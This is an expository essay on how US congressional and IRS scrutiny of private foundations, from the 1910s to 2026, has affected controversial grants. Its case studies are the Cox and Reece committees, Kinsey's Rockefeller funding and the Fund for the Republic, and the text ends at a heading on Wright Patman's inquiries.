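# Government scrutiny of American foundations and its effect on controversial grantmaking

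## How American foundations are regulated and what a chilling effect is

A private foundation is a tax-exempt charity that gets its money mainly from one person, family or company and usually spends it on grants to other organisations. American law leaves foundations largely free to choose which charitable causes they support, but Congress and federal agencies have repeatedly investigated them since the 1910s over what they fund, and some foundations have dropped the grants that drew attention. Whether a government can change what foundations fund without forbidding anything depends on what a foundation stands to lose. Showing that this has happened also requires evidence that the foundation changed its grants because it feared that loss.

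### Four ways to give

Most American charities have 501(c)(3) status, named after the section of the tax code that grants it. It exempts them from most income tax and lets their donors deduct gifts. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) classifies each of these organisations as either a public charity or a private foundation. Public charities are mostly churches, hospitals, universities and other bodies that raise money from many sources. Private foundations typically have one major source of money and make grants instead of running programmes. An organisation that does not meet the tests for a public charity is a private foundation by default, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026).

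Foundations face stricter rules than public charities, and many of those rules date from the Tax Reform Act of 1969. Foundations must pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, owe a 1.39 per cent tax on net investment income, and face penalty taxes on self-dealing and on "taxable expenditures" such as lobbying. A public charity may lobby within limits and pays no tax on most of its investment income. Donors can deduct cash gifts to a public charity of up to 60 per cent of their adjusted gross income, but the limit for gifts to a foundation is generally 30 per cent.

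A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor takes a tax deduction immediately, under the rules for gifts to public charities, and later recommends grants from the account. The law sets no minimum payout. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 1.8 million such accounts held $283 billion in 2023. Sponsors nearly always follow the donor's recommendation, but they make the final decision. Simani (2026), in *Wall Street's Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities*, found that sponsors tied to large financial firms can cut off a charity with little or no explanation.

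A donor can also avoid charity law by giving through their own company, usually a limited liability company. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative took this form in 2015. The donor gets no deduction until the company gives to a charity, but the company may lobby, invest for profit and pay for political work, and it does not have to publish a list of its grants.

These differences determine how much a funder would lose if its tax exemption were revoked. A foundation that earns 5 per cent on $1 billion owes about $0.7 million in tax on that $50 million of income. At the 21 per cent corporate rate it would owe $10.5 million, so the exemption is worth nearly $10 million a year, not counting any new gifts. A public charity that relies on donations would lose more in gifts and grants than in tax, because donors could no longer deduct what they gave and foundations risk a penalty tax when they make open-ended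 grants to organisations that are not charities. A donor-advised fund relies on the exemption of its sponsor, which has many other accounts to protect. A donor's own company has no exemption to lose.

### The means of scrutiny

Protect Democracy's *Nonprofit primer* (2025) describes Congress's tools, and Marquez's *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (2026) describes the IRS's. The table orders them only roughly from mildest to most severe, since a televised hearing can hurt a well-known foundation more than an unpublicized audit.

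| Means | Who can use it | Cost even if nobody finds wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Member's letter | Any senator or representative | Legal advice and bad publicity; a reply is voluntary |
| Committee request | A committee, through its chair | Searching the files; risk of a subpoena after a refusal |
| Subpoena | A House chair, usually alone; in the Senate, usually with a vote or minority consent | Compulsory disclosure; possible contempt charges for refusing |
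| Hearing | A committee | Public questioning, with penalties for false statements |
| Audit | The IRS | Staff time while examiners read the books and question officers |
| Revocation | The IRS | Legal fees and nervous donors while the case is open |
| New statute | Congress and the president | New taxes or limits for every foundation the law covers, whatever its conduct |
| Criminal case | The Justice Department | A long defence, and lost funding before any verdict |

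Most congressional scrutiny takes the forms near the top of the table. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL, 2025) counted at least 43 congressional investigations of nonprofits in 2023 and 2024. By October 2026, it had counted at least 85 in the Congress that began in January 2025. These involved more than 150 actions, including at least eight subpoenas, and 14 per cent of the actions targeted funders. ICNL relies on press releases, letter archives and media reports, so its count probably misses letters that both sides kept private.

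A voluntary letter puts pressure on a nonprofit because a subpoena can follow. The House Ways and Means Committee (2026) asked The People's Forum, a left-wing group in New York, for information in 2025. The group's lawyers declined that September and raised legal objections again in May 2026, and in July the committee turned to subpoenas. Complying is also risky, because the documents will probably become public. A lawyer told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that nonprofits receiving their first such letter often overlook this and hand over documents in the hope that the matter will go away.

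Congressional subpoenas are hard to challenge in court. House committee chairs can issue them after notifying the senior member of the minority, and the recipient cannot ask a court to quash them, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *Congressional Investigations in the 119th Congress* (2026). A valid subpoena needs a legislative purpose and must be no broader than that purpose requires. But *Congressional Subpoenas* (Armstrong, Hariharan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a recipient often cannot raise these defences in court until the House or Senate has voted to hold it in contempt. Contempt is a misdemeanour that carries one to twelve months in prison. A foundation that believes a subpoena is unlawful may therefore have to defy it and risk prosecution before a court will consider its objections.

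The Justice Department decides whether to bring that prosecution, so the threat is greatest when one party controls both Congress and the administration, as Republicans did in 2025 and 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take over the committees in January. Inside Political Law's *Congressional Investigations* has already advised conservative organisations and donors to prepare. Republicans will lose the power to issue subpoenas but can still send letters. Semafor's *Republicans plot to counter Democrat probes* reported before the vote that some Republicans expect a friendly Justice Department to act on informal referrals.

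Measures at the bottom of the table can do harm while they are still pending. Negotiators of the 2025 tax law considered new taxes on private foundations, and *Foundations are emphasizing their community services to counter narratives of fraud* (Pollard, 2026) mentions this among the reasons for the sector's unease. In April 2026 the Justice Department charged the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, with defrauding its donors (*Southern Poverty Law Center Hit With 11-Count Indictment*, The NonProfit Times, 2026). Donor-advised fund sponsors then declared the centre ineligible for grants, Simani found, so the charges alone cut off that source of funding.

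### What counts as a chilling effect

Youn (2013) gives the usual legal definition: a chilling effect occurs when government action indirectly deters a speaker from exercising First Amendment rights. Open Society Foundations' *The Concept of Chilling Effect* (2021) adds that people may fear informal consequences, such as smear campaigns, as much as formal proceedings. For foundations, a chilling effect occurs when a foundation gives up lawful activity, such as a grant it would otherwise have made, because it fears government investigation or punishment. The term does not cover a foundation that is following a rule, such as one that stops lobbying because the 1969 law taxes lobbying, or one that is acting on new information, such as one that ends a grant because an inquiry exposed real fraud by the grantee.

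"Retreat" is a wider term, covering any decision to end, shrink, hide or avoid a kind of grant under outside pressure, including pressure from newspapers or business partners.

American courts have not settled how much proof a chill requires. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, traces the inconsistency through the Supreme Court's cases. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Court rejected a suit by people who said that Army surveillance had frightened them out of lawful protest, because a "subjective" chill was not a concrete injury. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists, although the state kept the lists confidential and the federal government already had them. The dissenters objected that the majority did not require the plaintiffs to show any actual burden.

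The Court went further in April 2026, holding unanimously in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that a state subpoena for a nonprofit's donor information injures the nonprofit as soon as officials issue it, because it deters donors (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026). The target, a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, could therefore sue before any court had enforced the demand. That ruling concerned a state attorney general, and Armstrong and colleagues, writing three months later, still describe early challenges to congressional subpoenas as very difficult. Historians also still need evidence about a particular grant to say that scrutiny ended it, even if a judge can accept that a subpoena is likely to deter somebody.

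### When a foundation drops a grant

The incentive is simple enough to write down. Let V be the value that a foundation sees in a controversial grant, over and above the next-best use of the same money. Let Δp be the amount by which the grant raises the chance of an inquiry, and C the full expected cost of an inquiry to the foundation. A foundation that weighs these up coolly drops the grant when

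Δp × C > V

The example below compares two foundations considering the same $200,000 grant. The figures are invented, except for the tax rates used to calculate the loss from revocation. That calculation assumes a 5 per cent return and treats the extra tax as a permanent yearly cost, discounted at 5 per cent.

| Invented example | Large foundation | Small foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | $1 billion | $20 million |
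| Value of the grant over the next-best use (V) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Added chance of an inquiry (Δp) | 3% | 3% |
| Lawyers and staff time | $2 million | $2 million |
| Loss if the inquiry ends in revocation | $196 million | $3.9 million |
| Chance that it ends that way | 1% | 1% |
| Expected cost of an inquiry (C) | $3.96 million | $2.04 million |
| Δp × C | $119,000 | $61,000 |
| Decision | Drops the grant | Makes the grant |

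The large foundation backs out, even though it can afford the lawyers far more easily, because it has a larger endowment to protect and the value of the grant does not grow with the endowment. The chance that this grant leads to revocation is only 3 in 10,000, but revocation would be so expensive that it accounts for half of the expected cost. Dropping the grant also seems to matter little, since $200,000 is 0.4 per cent of the $50 million that the foundation must pay out each year anyway.

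The inequality depends on the foundation's own estimate of the risk. Officials can raise that estimate without contacting the foundation, by investigating one of its peers or by making threats vague enough that many funders think they might be next. The most exposed grants are those that a board likes only mildly and that outsiders could easily attack. The model leaves out some of trustees' possible motives. They may fear for their own reputations more than for the endowment, or may think that giving way once invites the next demand. It also leaves out alternatives to dropping the grant, such as moving it to a less visible vehicle.

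### Oversight and retaliation

Scrutiny of foundations can still be legitimate, because the public has money at stake. The Congressional Research Service puts the tax subsidies for charity at $78 billion for fiscal year 2026, excluding the estate-tax deduction and charities' untaxed earnings. A donor to a foundation takes the deduction now, but the money may sit invested for decades. Critics on both the left and the right object to this subsidy. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), written from the left, estimates that taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of each dollar that the richest Americans donate, and calls such wealth "accountable to almost no one". The income-tax deduction alone is now worth at most 35 cents per dollar, so the rest of the 73 cents has to come from other taxes that the donor avoids. On the right, JD Vance complained as a Senate candidate in 2021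 that Americans were "actively subsidizing the people who are destroying this country" (quoted in Pollard).

Congress needs to know how foundations behave to write sensible tax law, and the IRS has to check that exempt organisations meet the conditions of their exemption. Marquez acknowledges the government's interest in these checks but warns of political misuse. A foundation that enriches its founder or secretly pays for a candidate's campaign should fear an audit.

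Oversight becomes retaliation when officials choose a target for its views. The Supreme Court has said that Congress may not "expose for the sake of exposure", though Protect Democracy notes that challenges on this ground have usually failed. Motives are often mixed and officials seldom admit to improper ones, so the practical test is whether a funder with the opposite politics and the same conduct would have received the same letter. Questions about payout, self-dealing or lobbying follow the tax rules, while a demand to name every grantee in a disfavoured field does not obviously follow any. Lawful, even-handed oversight can still chill grantmaking, because it too raises Δp for grants near a legal line, so finding a chill does not prove that the government acted in bad faith.

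### How to tell whether scrutiny was the cause

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If scrutiny led a funder to end a grant, the grant should have ended after the funder learned of the scrutiny and before its normal term was up. That timing alone proves little, since foundations end grants every year.

Internal documents are better evidence, such as board minutes, memos or letters in which the people deciding gave their reasons. Some archives for the 1950s and 1960s are open. Recent cases will be harder to study, partly because scrutiny changes what people write down. Protect Democracy reminds organisations under investigation that anything in writing could become public. Surveys fill some of the gap. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Evolving Foundation Responses to a Sector in Crisis* (2026), for instance, draws on surveys from May 2026 that asked whether grantmaking practices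 had changed. But a foundation leader may prefer to call a retreat a change of strategy, or may not know which it was.

Comparing scrutinized funders with similar ones that escaped scrutiny can help separate a chilling effect from other causes. If both groups cut the same kind of grant at the same time, the cause was probably something else, such as a fall in the stock market or a fashion in the field. This test tends to understate a chilling effect, because news of the scrutiny may have frightened the comparison funders just as much.

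A foundation may also change its grantmaking for internal reasons. A new president often brings a new strategy, and some grants end because the project finished or failed. Even these changes can be partly political, since a nervous board may pick a cautious president.

Grants that a foundation never made are the hardest to count. Its public tax return lists the grants it paid, but not the proposals that a programme officer quietly discouraged or that applicants never wrote because they knew they would be refused. Total spending doesn't reveal them either, because a private foundation has to meet its 5 per cent payout. The money from a dropped grant goes to a safer cause, and the total barely changes. Any trace will be in the mix of grants, and identifying it requires a guess about what the mix would have been without the scrutiny.

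## The Cox and Reece committees and the grants dropped in the 1950s

The first federal inquiry to alarm a large foundation was the Commission on Industrial Relations, which Congress created in 1912 to find out why American strikes so often turned violent. Its chairman, the Kansas City lawyer Frank Walsh, turned his attention to the Rockefeller family after April 1914, when militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado. About twenty people died, eleven of them children. The Rockefellers controlled the largest of the mining companies. Later that year the Rockefeller Foundation, then a year old, hired William Lyon Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister, to study industrial relations. King also advised John D. Rockefeller Jr. on the strike, and Walsh argued that the family was using a charity to protect its business.

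The foundation let King finish his study but then avoided labour questions, and until the late 1920s it concentrated on public health and medicine. When Rockefeller money returned to social research, it went mainly through universities and intermediaries such as the Social Science Research Council, which chose the projects. Congress had passed no law requiring any of this. Some of the change was reasonable, since King had worked for both the foundation and the Rockefeller family, but the foundation could have fixed that conflict of interest without giving up the subject.

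### The Cox committee

The *Final Report of the Select Committee to Investigate Foundations and Other Organizations* (1953) says that critics in 1915 feared foundations would serve wealth and reaction, while critics in the early 1950s feared foundations had turned against capitalism. The House committee thought neither fear justified.

Eugene Cox, the conservative Georgia Democrat who founded the Cox committee, first proposed an inquiry in August 1951, citing a series of studies of civil liberties at Cornell University as one example of a subversive grant. That resolution died in committee. In April 1952 the House approved a second, House Resolution 561, by 194 votes to 158, with 100 Democrats and 94 Republicans in favour, as the Capital Research Center's *Leaders of Aggressive Congressional Investigations of Philanthropy* records. It directed the committee to look for foundations that spent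 money on "un-American and subversive activities" or on purposes "not in the interest or tradition of the United States", a test that no tax rule contained.

The Cox committee had $75,000 and less than six months. It sent questionnaires to more than 1,500 organisations, interviewed over 200 people and heard about forty witnesses. It never established how many foundations there were, because it could not get the executive order it needed to inspect their tax returns. It estimated that slightly more than a thousand had an endowment of at least $50,000 and an active giving programme, with combined assets of about $2.6 billion.

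Foundation presidents brought lists of their own mistaken grants to the hearings. Time's *The Grubstakers* reported that Dean Rusk, then president of the Rockefeller Foundation and later secretary of state, put its questionable grants at about $2 million out of $470 million. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace counted $246,000, about 1 per cent of its spending. Most of this money had gone to the Institute of Pacific Relations, a research and discussion body that a Senate subcommittee had just condemned. It received $1,885,359 of the Rockefeller total and $182,000 of Carnegie's. The rest was mostly small grants, such as $15,684 to the French physicist and Communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie for work in physics.

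Cox died on 24 December 1952, and the committee reported a week later. It believed that the Communist Party had tried to infiltrate foundations and had captured a few small ones, but that very few Communists had reached positions of influence. It judged the large foundations "guilty principally of indulging the same gullibility" as many other loyal Americans. The committee praised their spending abroad and defended their support for social science, remarking that many citizens confused the word "social" with "socialism". It recommended that all foundations publish their grants. It left the question of whether families used foundations to avoid tax or keep control of companies to the tax-writing committee. Wright Patman later pursued these financial issues.

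The committee's favourable verdict depended partly on promises of future caution. It excused past grants because foundations said they were now "constantly alert" to subversives, and because it thought their mistakes "unlikely to be repeated". It wanted "meticulous screening" of scholars in Russian studies. It counted 81 Guggenheim fellows, out of more than 2,000, whom official bodies had mentioned unfavourably or cited repeatedly, and warned that foundations funding individuals were more exposed than those funding institutions. A careful foundation officer could conclude that the safest grants were those to large universities for uncontroversial subjects.

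### The Reece committee

B. Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican and former chairman of his party's national committee, signed the Cox committee's 1953 report but added a note admitting that he had missed some of the hearings. He suggested that the next Congress continue the inquiry, because foundations spent large untaxed sums "without public accountability or official supervision of any sort". Republicans had just won the House. Reece called the Cox inquiry "unfinished business", and in July 1953 the House voted 209 to 163 for a second one. One reason he gave was the Fund for the Republic, which the Ford Foundation had recently endowed to defend civil liberties. In February 1954 Reece asked for up to $120,000 more in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 433* (1954), well above the Cox committee's entire budget.

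The research director, former banker Norman Dodd, finished a staff report that April. *The Dodd Report to the Reece Committee on Foundations* (Dodd, 1954) listed eight criticisms of the Cox committee. Some were fair: the committee had had too little time, had examined few foundations and had not put trustees under oath. Dodd also objected that it had not asked foundations why they did not support "projects of a pro-American type", but this question was about opinions, and an honest answer could not have shown whether a foundation had broken a rule.

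Dodd then reasoned backwards from a "revolution" that he believed had taken place between 1933 and 1936. He wrote that it had shifted responsibility for Americans' economic welfare to the federal executive, peacefully and with the consent of most voters. He argued that voters would have consented only if education had prepared them, and that foundations, chiefly those of Carnegie and Rockefeller, had paid for much of the work that changed education. He therefore sent his staff to look for a purposeful relationship between foundations, schools and government, and they reported one that went back to 1903. A group of learned councils and teachers' associations, joined in what he called an "interlock", supposedly ran it.

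The argument's explanation for the voters' consent fails because the Great Depression is a much simpler reason for Americans to have wanted federal help in 1933. Time reported that Rusk made this point in a sworn reply. Dodd himself warned that none of his conclusions should "be considered proved". One of his suspicious facts was that only a few of the nearly 1,000 colleges that answered his questions about grants had received any, but he also gave an innocent explanation, which was that at first only a few had employed scholars in such new subjects.

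Public hearings began in May 1954. Reece declared there was evidence of a "diabolical conspiracy". According to The Harvard Crimson's *Private Foundations Charged With Subversion of Morals*, one witness said Alfred Kinsey's research on sex was weakening American morals, and another criticised Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma*, a study of race relations, for dwelling on what was shoddy in American society. Wayne Hays, an Ohio Democrat on the committee, defended the foundations throughout. The committee ended the hearings before the large foundations could testify, so they had to answer in writing.

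The committee split when it reported in December 1954. Its three Republicans signed a volume of more than 400 pages, while Hays and the other Democrat, Gracie Pfost of Idaho, angrily dissented from the methods and findings. The majority conceded that, with some exceptions, foundations had not directly supported organisations that helped communism. According to Philanthropy Daily, it then defined "subversion" as undermining "vitally protective concepts and principles" and found some of the larger foundations guilty of that. Two of the three Republicans, Reece and Angier Goodwin of Massachusetts, had signed the favourable Cox report less than two years earlier.

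Alongside the conspiracy theory was a better argument, which René Wormser, the committee's general counsel, developed at length four years later in *Foundations: Their Power and Influence*. He argued that a handful of foundations supplied much of the outside money for social research and passed a good deal of it through a few councils with overlapping boards, with salaried officers making most of the decisions. A young scholar who needed a grant would learn which subjects and methods those officers liked, so a whole discipline could lean one way without anybody ordering it to. He thought that American social science had come to favour measurement over moral principle and government planning over private enterprise, and that taxpayers were subsidising the process without having any say in it.

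Later scholarship gives some support to part of this argument. In *The Constitution of Behavioralism*, Hauptmann (2009) studied how a Ford Foundation programme changed American political science in the 1950s. Ford was by far the largest private source of outside money for social science. It gave universities large grants they had not applied for, pressed them to build new interdisciplinary programmes and paid to train scholars in statistics. Researchers who wanted money learned to describe their work in Ford's terms. Ford's influence had limits. For example, the University of California at Berkeley left a $300,000 grant from 1950 untouched for eight years. Hauptmann still considers the effect on political science profound, although Ford's officers had shown little interest in the discipline.

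The Cox committee had heard a similar complaint from people it thought well informed, who said that grants were moving universities' centre of gravity outside the universities. It declined to give an opinion. Reece's inquiry could have studied that question. Such a study would have pointed towards public disclosure of grants, or more sources of funding, without requiring proof that anyone was disloyal. By calling the problem subversion, the majority made a claim about motives that its evidence could not support. It also left no clear limit on what Congress might condemn. In a speech in January 1955, Robert Hutchins, president of the Fund for the Republic, asked why a committee that could charge a foundation with empiricism could not charge a college with Presbyterianism.

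### Kinsey and the Rockefeller Foundation

Hutchins and Wormser, the committee's lawyer, agreed that the inquiry had affected foundations. Hutchins asked, "Who will venture now?", meaning that foundations would avoid risky grants from then on. Wormser wrote that the hearings had led to "major changes in personnel and in operating principles". Both had a reason to claim an effect, since Hutchins wanted to show that the inquiry had done damage and Wormser wanted to show that it had achieved something.

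The best-documented of the grants that stopped was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for Kinsey, a zoologist at Indiana University who collected the sexual histories of thousands of Americans. The foundation paid for much of his work through a National Research Council committee that chose the projects. Kinsey received $1,600 in 1941 and was getting $40,000 a year by 1947, half of what the foundation gave the committee, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the foundation's papers. His book on men became a best-seller in 1948. His 1953 book on women caused more outrage, and the foundation ended its support in 1954.

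The Rockefeller Foundation's archives contain a good explanation, unrelated to Congress, for the end of Kinsey's funding. In December 1948, well before Cox proposed an inquiry, the foundation's medical director, Alan Gregg, noted that royalties from Kinsey's book were far larger than the grant that had helped to produce it. Gregg was Kinsey's chief ally, and even he suggested reducing the support gradually. Critics also said that Kinsey's sample contained too many white, college-educated volunteers. The foundation sent statisticians to Indiana, but Kinsey rejected their advice to use smaller groups.

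In May 1949 the trustees renewed the money for three years, although they knew about the royalties and the public criticism, on condition that the royalties also went into the research. Before 1954, however, Gregg became vice president and lost charge of the grant to Warren Weaver, a senior colleague who vehemently opposed it, and Congress began to use Kinsey's work against the foundation. The archive centre concludes that the controversy had become "wearying" and that Kinsey's financial success gave the foundation a reason to cut ties. Kinsey had to scramble for other money afterwards, so the royalties evidently did not cover what he wanted to do.

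The centre also reports that Rockefeller funding for sex research as a whole ended in 1954. Royalties could explain why the foundation dropped Kinsey, but not why it dropped the whole field. Congressional pressure probably helped end his grant, which had already lost its defender inside the foundation. The grant was also easy to sacrifice, at $40,000 a year from an institution with about $300 million in assets. Kinsey had warned Gregg in 1949 that the public would take a withdrawal as a vote of no confidence in the research, and that prospect may have made withdrawal more attractive to a foundation under attack.

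### The Institute of Pacific Relations

The Institute of Pacific Relations, founded in 1925, organised conferences between countries around the Pacific and published hundreds of books, including much of the important research on modern Asia. After the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, critics accused it of having helped them. Senator Pat McCarran's Internal Security Subcommittee spent more than a year examining its files and in 1952 called it an instrument of Communist policy. Historians have generally rejected the charge that it "lost" China, although several people connected with it were Communists.

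The Carnegie endowment's $182,000 covered the years 1926 to 1939, so its payments had ended more than a decade before the Senate inquiry and were not stopped because of it. The Rockefeller Foundation's reasons for ending its support, which totalled $1.9 million, are harder to judge. During the 1950s the large foundations that had supported the institute stopped funding it and turned to new centres for Asian studies at Harvard, Columbia, Berkeley and other universities. These centres had their own students and libraries, and a foundation might reasonably have preferred them in any political climate. A university was also a much safer recipient than an organisation Congress had attacked, so academic and political motives both favoured the new centres.

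The tax agency did more damage than either House committee. In 1955 it withdrew the institute's exemption, alleging that the institute had spread controversial and partisan propaganda and tried to influence government policy. The propaganda charge drew on a rule from soon after the First World War, under which groups formed to spread "controversial or partisan propaganda" were not educational. *The Taxation of Ideology* (Lehrfeld, 1969) showed that in the early years the agency exempted groups arguing for protective tariffs or national defence, but not one that argued for better labour laws. Lehrfeld called this "the rule of overdog" because it favoured those who held the prevailing opinion.

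The institute fought the revocation in court for years and won in 1959, when the judgment rejected all the agency's allegations. The victory came too late to save the institute, which dissolved in 1960. Some donors had supported it as a free-speech cause and moved on once the case was over. Government action clearly helped destroy the institute, but fear was only one of the ways it did so. A foundation that stopped funding the institute after reading the Senate's evidence about the staff may have been acting on new information, and one that stopped after the revocation was responding to a formal ruling that had not yet been overturned.

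### Ford's behavioural sciences programme

In 1957 the Ford Foundation closed a much larger programme, its Behavioral Sciences Division. The division had made 218 grants worth nearly $24 million to 85 institutions in six years, according to Empire ADC's *Ford Foundation records, Behavioral Sciences Division, Office Files of Bernard Berelson, 1951-1966*. It closed a little over two years after the report of the Reece committee, whose main target had been social science.

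Ford had been cautious about the subject even before Cox's first resolution. Donald Marquis, the psychologist who planned the division in 1950, chose the name "behavioral sciences" partly because people associated "social science" with social reform and socialism. Many trustees still considered the programme unscientific or too controversial, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The division's director, Bernard Berelson, organised a conference on school desegregation but could not develop a programme from it that the trustees would accept. Ford also considered his proposals for research on Indigenous peoples and on race in the South too controversial. The foundation's president, Rowan Gaither, protected the division for years, and it closed soon after Henry Heald replaced him.

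Berelson gave two accounts of the programme's closure. In his final report, written at the time, he suggested that the programme had made enemies by starting its own projects, refusing universities' requests for unrestricted departmental money and seeming to have a "line". These are ordinary disputes between a funder and its applicants. In a 1972 interview, he began by saying that he did not really know and doubted whether anybody did, but went on to say that the political concerns of the period had been "closely involved". He recalled that some well-placed people believed closing the programme had been Heald's "price of admission" to the presidency.

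The second account is plausible, but it is hearsay from fifteen years after the event. The closure also seems to have been orderly rather than panicked. In the last year, Berelson made his largest set of grants ever, to keep the work going for a few more years. By 1957 Democrats had controlled the House for two years and Reece had no committee. If Congress influenced the closure, it probably did so by strengthening the position of trustees who had never liked the programme. The trustees' earlier refusals to fund work on race are better evidence of political caution than the closure is, though those too may have come from their own conservatism.

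### The gifts of 1955

Some of Ford's critics also saw its most generous act as a retreat. In December 1955 the foundation announced gifts of about $500 million to private colleges, hospitals and medical schools across the country, roughly twenty times what its behavioural sciences programme spent in total. Hardly anyone could object to higher pay for professors or better hospital wards. That same month, a member of the Fund for the Republic's board was trying to remove Hutchins, with Henry Ford II's encouragement.

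The Ford Foundation had a financial reason to make the gifts when it did. Most of its wealth was in Ford Motor Company shares, and it was about to sell a large block of them in their first public offering, in January 1956. It had far more money than its staff could distribute through small projects, and a few very large gifts would have solved that problem with or without congressional scrutiny. The trustees may well have welcomed the goodwill, but no controversial programme had to close to pay for the gifts. The gifts show where the foundation was comfortable spending a great deal of money, which is weak evidence that it feared Congress.

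### Grants that survived an attack

In 1951 Cox denounced a group of Cornell studies funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. The foundation gave Cornell $167,500 for them between 1944 and 1952, including $110,000 in 1948 for research on how federal and state governments were pursuing subversives, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. A newspaper columnist attacked Walter Gellhorn, a Columbia law professor who helped write the studies. Gellhorn went to see Joseph Willits, the foundation's director of social sciences, and asked whether his involvement was an embarrassment. Willits replied that only poor or dishonest work embarrassed the foundation.

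The project produced what it promised, so the end of its grants in 1952, the year of the Cox inquiry, does not by itself show a retreat. The series ran to nine books, including a study of the House Un-American Activities Committee, and the director's summary volume appeared in 1956. Willits, who trusted the project's director as Gregg had trusted Kinsey, remained in his post while the work was under way.

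In a bolder experiment, the Ford Foundation set up the Fund for the Republic to oppose restrictions on freedom of thought and expression. It gave the Fund $1 million in 1951 and another $14 million in February 1953, on a motion by Henry Ford II. According to Princeton University Library's *Fund for the Republic Records*, the Fund had its own board, the foundation would neither manage its affairs nor review it each year, and payments could be suspended only if the Fund lost its tax exemption or departed from its purpose. Hutchins later joked that the Fund was a "wholly disowned subsidiary" of the Ford Foundation.

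The Fund for the Republic was timid in its first year, rejecting 46 applications and approving four grants worth $174,500. The Reece committee pursued it for about two years, and Wormser demanded what he called the "obstetrical and gynecological facts" of its birth. Despite this pressure, the board chose Hutchins, already a favourite target of the right, as its new president in 1954. By the end of his first year, grants and appropriations had passed $1.6 million, about nine times the total for the Fund's first year.

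The Fund for the Republic's money went to the subjects that Congress was most sensitive about. One study documented how the Army gave "undesirable" discharges to draftees because of their relatives' beliefs or their own political activity before they entered the service. Another presented fifty cases of federal employees accused under the government's security programme, including a postal worker charged with having Communist art at home. The pictures were reproductions of works by Picasso, Matisse, Renoir and Modigliani. *The Fund for the Republic Faces McCarthyism* (Reeves, 1969) recounts that the Fund even gave $22,000 in September 1955 to help a Senate subcommittee on constitutional rights with its transcripts and questionnaires.

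The Fund came under the most pressure after the Reece committee had finished. In 1955 Hutchins and his deputy, W. H. Ferry, said that they would not hesitate to hire former Communists or people who had cited the Fifth Amendment in refusing to testify. Within days the IRS, the House Un-American Activities Committee and the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee began investigating the Fund. Time reported that the head of the American Legion had accused it of "giving comfort to the enemies of America". The IRS investigation was the most dangerous. Treasury officials had given the Fund an unqualified tax exemption in January 1954, but some of its directors already feared that Hutchins was crossing the line from education into propaganda, the ground on which the institute lost its exemption that same year. Losing the exemption would also have allowed Ford to suspend payments. The IRS did not revoke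 it, and the Fund continued to operate.

Ford distanced itself from the Fund. Henry Ford II received many angry letters and told a colleague that they had affected him. He questioned the Fund's methods publicly and accused Hutchins and Ferry of poor judgment. Privately, he urged Erwin Griswold, the dean of Harvard Law School and a member of the Fund's board, to lead an effort to remove both men. Griswold wrote to the board in December that Hutchins had to go. In January 1956 the directors argued for thirteen hours and kept him.

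However, they attached conditions. Lawyers would have to approve every staff recommendation before the board saw it, and the board would have to approve every award unanimously. Although the Fund was created to defend people against political tests, it would apply one to its own staff by never employing a Communist, a former Communist or anyone who had invoked the Fifth Amendment.

Later that year Hutchins began to lose interest in grantmaking. He was tired of spending time and money defending the Fund, and he thought its studies lacked a common idea. He wanted a permanent group of thinkers to discuss the principles of a free society. Two senior staff members objected that the Fund should keep to its original task, and both eventually resigned. In 1959 the board committed its remaining money to Hutchins's plan, the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in Santa Barbara. The attacks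 contributed to this change, but so did Hutchins's lifelong preference for ideas over administration, and he had to persuade a reluctant board. Ford's embarrassment did not stop the Fund's work, largely because Ford had committed the money in advance and kept little power to take it back.

### How far foundations retreated

Congress never passed the Cox committee's draft bill, which would have made foundations publicly disclose every grantee, and the Reece report produced no legislation. In 1954 Congress did forbid charities to take part in election campaigns, through an amendment by Senator Lyndon Johnson, but none of these disputed grants involved a campaign. Apart from the institute's loss of its exemption, the law did not force foundations to stop anything.

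The sums that can be tied to scrutiny are small. The most convincing loss is Kinsey's $40,000 a year, though his royalties and Weaver's opposition also contributed to it. Most of the institute's money moved to the universities along with its subject. The only large item is Ford's behavioural sciences programme, which spent about $4 million a year, equal to 3 per cent of what the thousand or so endowed foundations had spent in 1950, but the evidence for political pressure there is mostly rumour. Over the same years the Rockefeller Foundation funded the Cornell studies to completion, and the Fund for the Republic increased its spending while Reece was investigating it.

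Foundations changed more by choosing grantees differently than by closing programmes. They told the Cox committee that they had become more watchful, and an officer who meant to keep that promise would turn down applicants whose names might cause trouble. The Fund required its directors' unanimous consent, so any one of them could veto a proposal, and the most controversial proposals were the most likely to be vetoed.

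## Wright Patman's inquiries and the 1969 hearings

Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, started investigating foundations in 1961 and was still doing so in 1969. He had spent much of his career attacking banks, chain stores and the Federal Reserve, and he saw foundations as another way for rich families to keep economic power. He worked through a panel of the House Small Business Committee that the Rockefeller Archive Center calls "a sub-committee of one". He mostly read tax returns and financial statements, rather than looking for subversive grants as Cox and Reece had.

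Patman's first report, published in December 1962, covered 534 foundations from 1951 to 1960. The seventh, the House Select Committee on Small Business' *Tax-exempt Foundations and Charitable Trusts* (1969), covered 647, and by then he had produced more than 5,000 pages. In one report he counted 111 foundations that each owned at least a tenth of some class of a company's stock. Together they held stakes of that size in 263 companies, according to Fishman (2020), in *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty*.

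### How a family could give away a company and keep it

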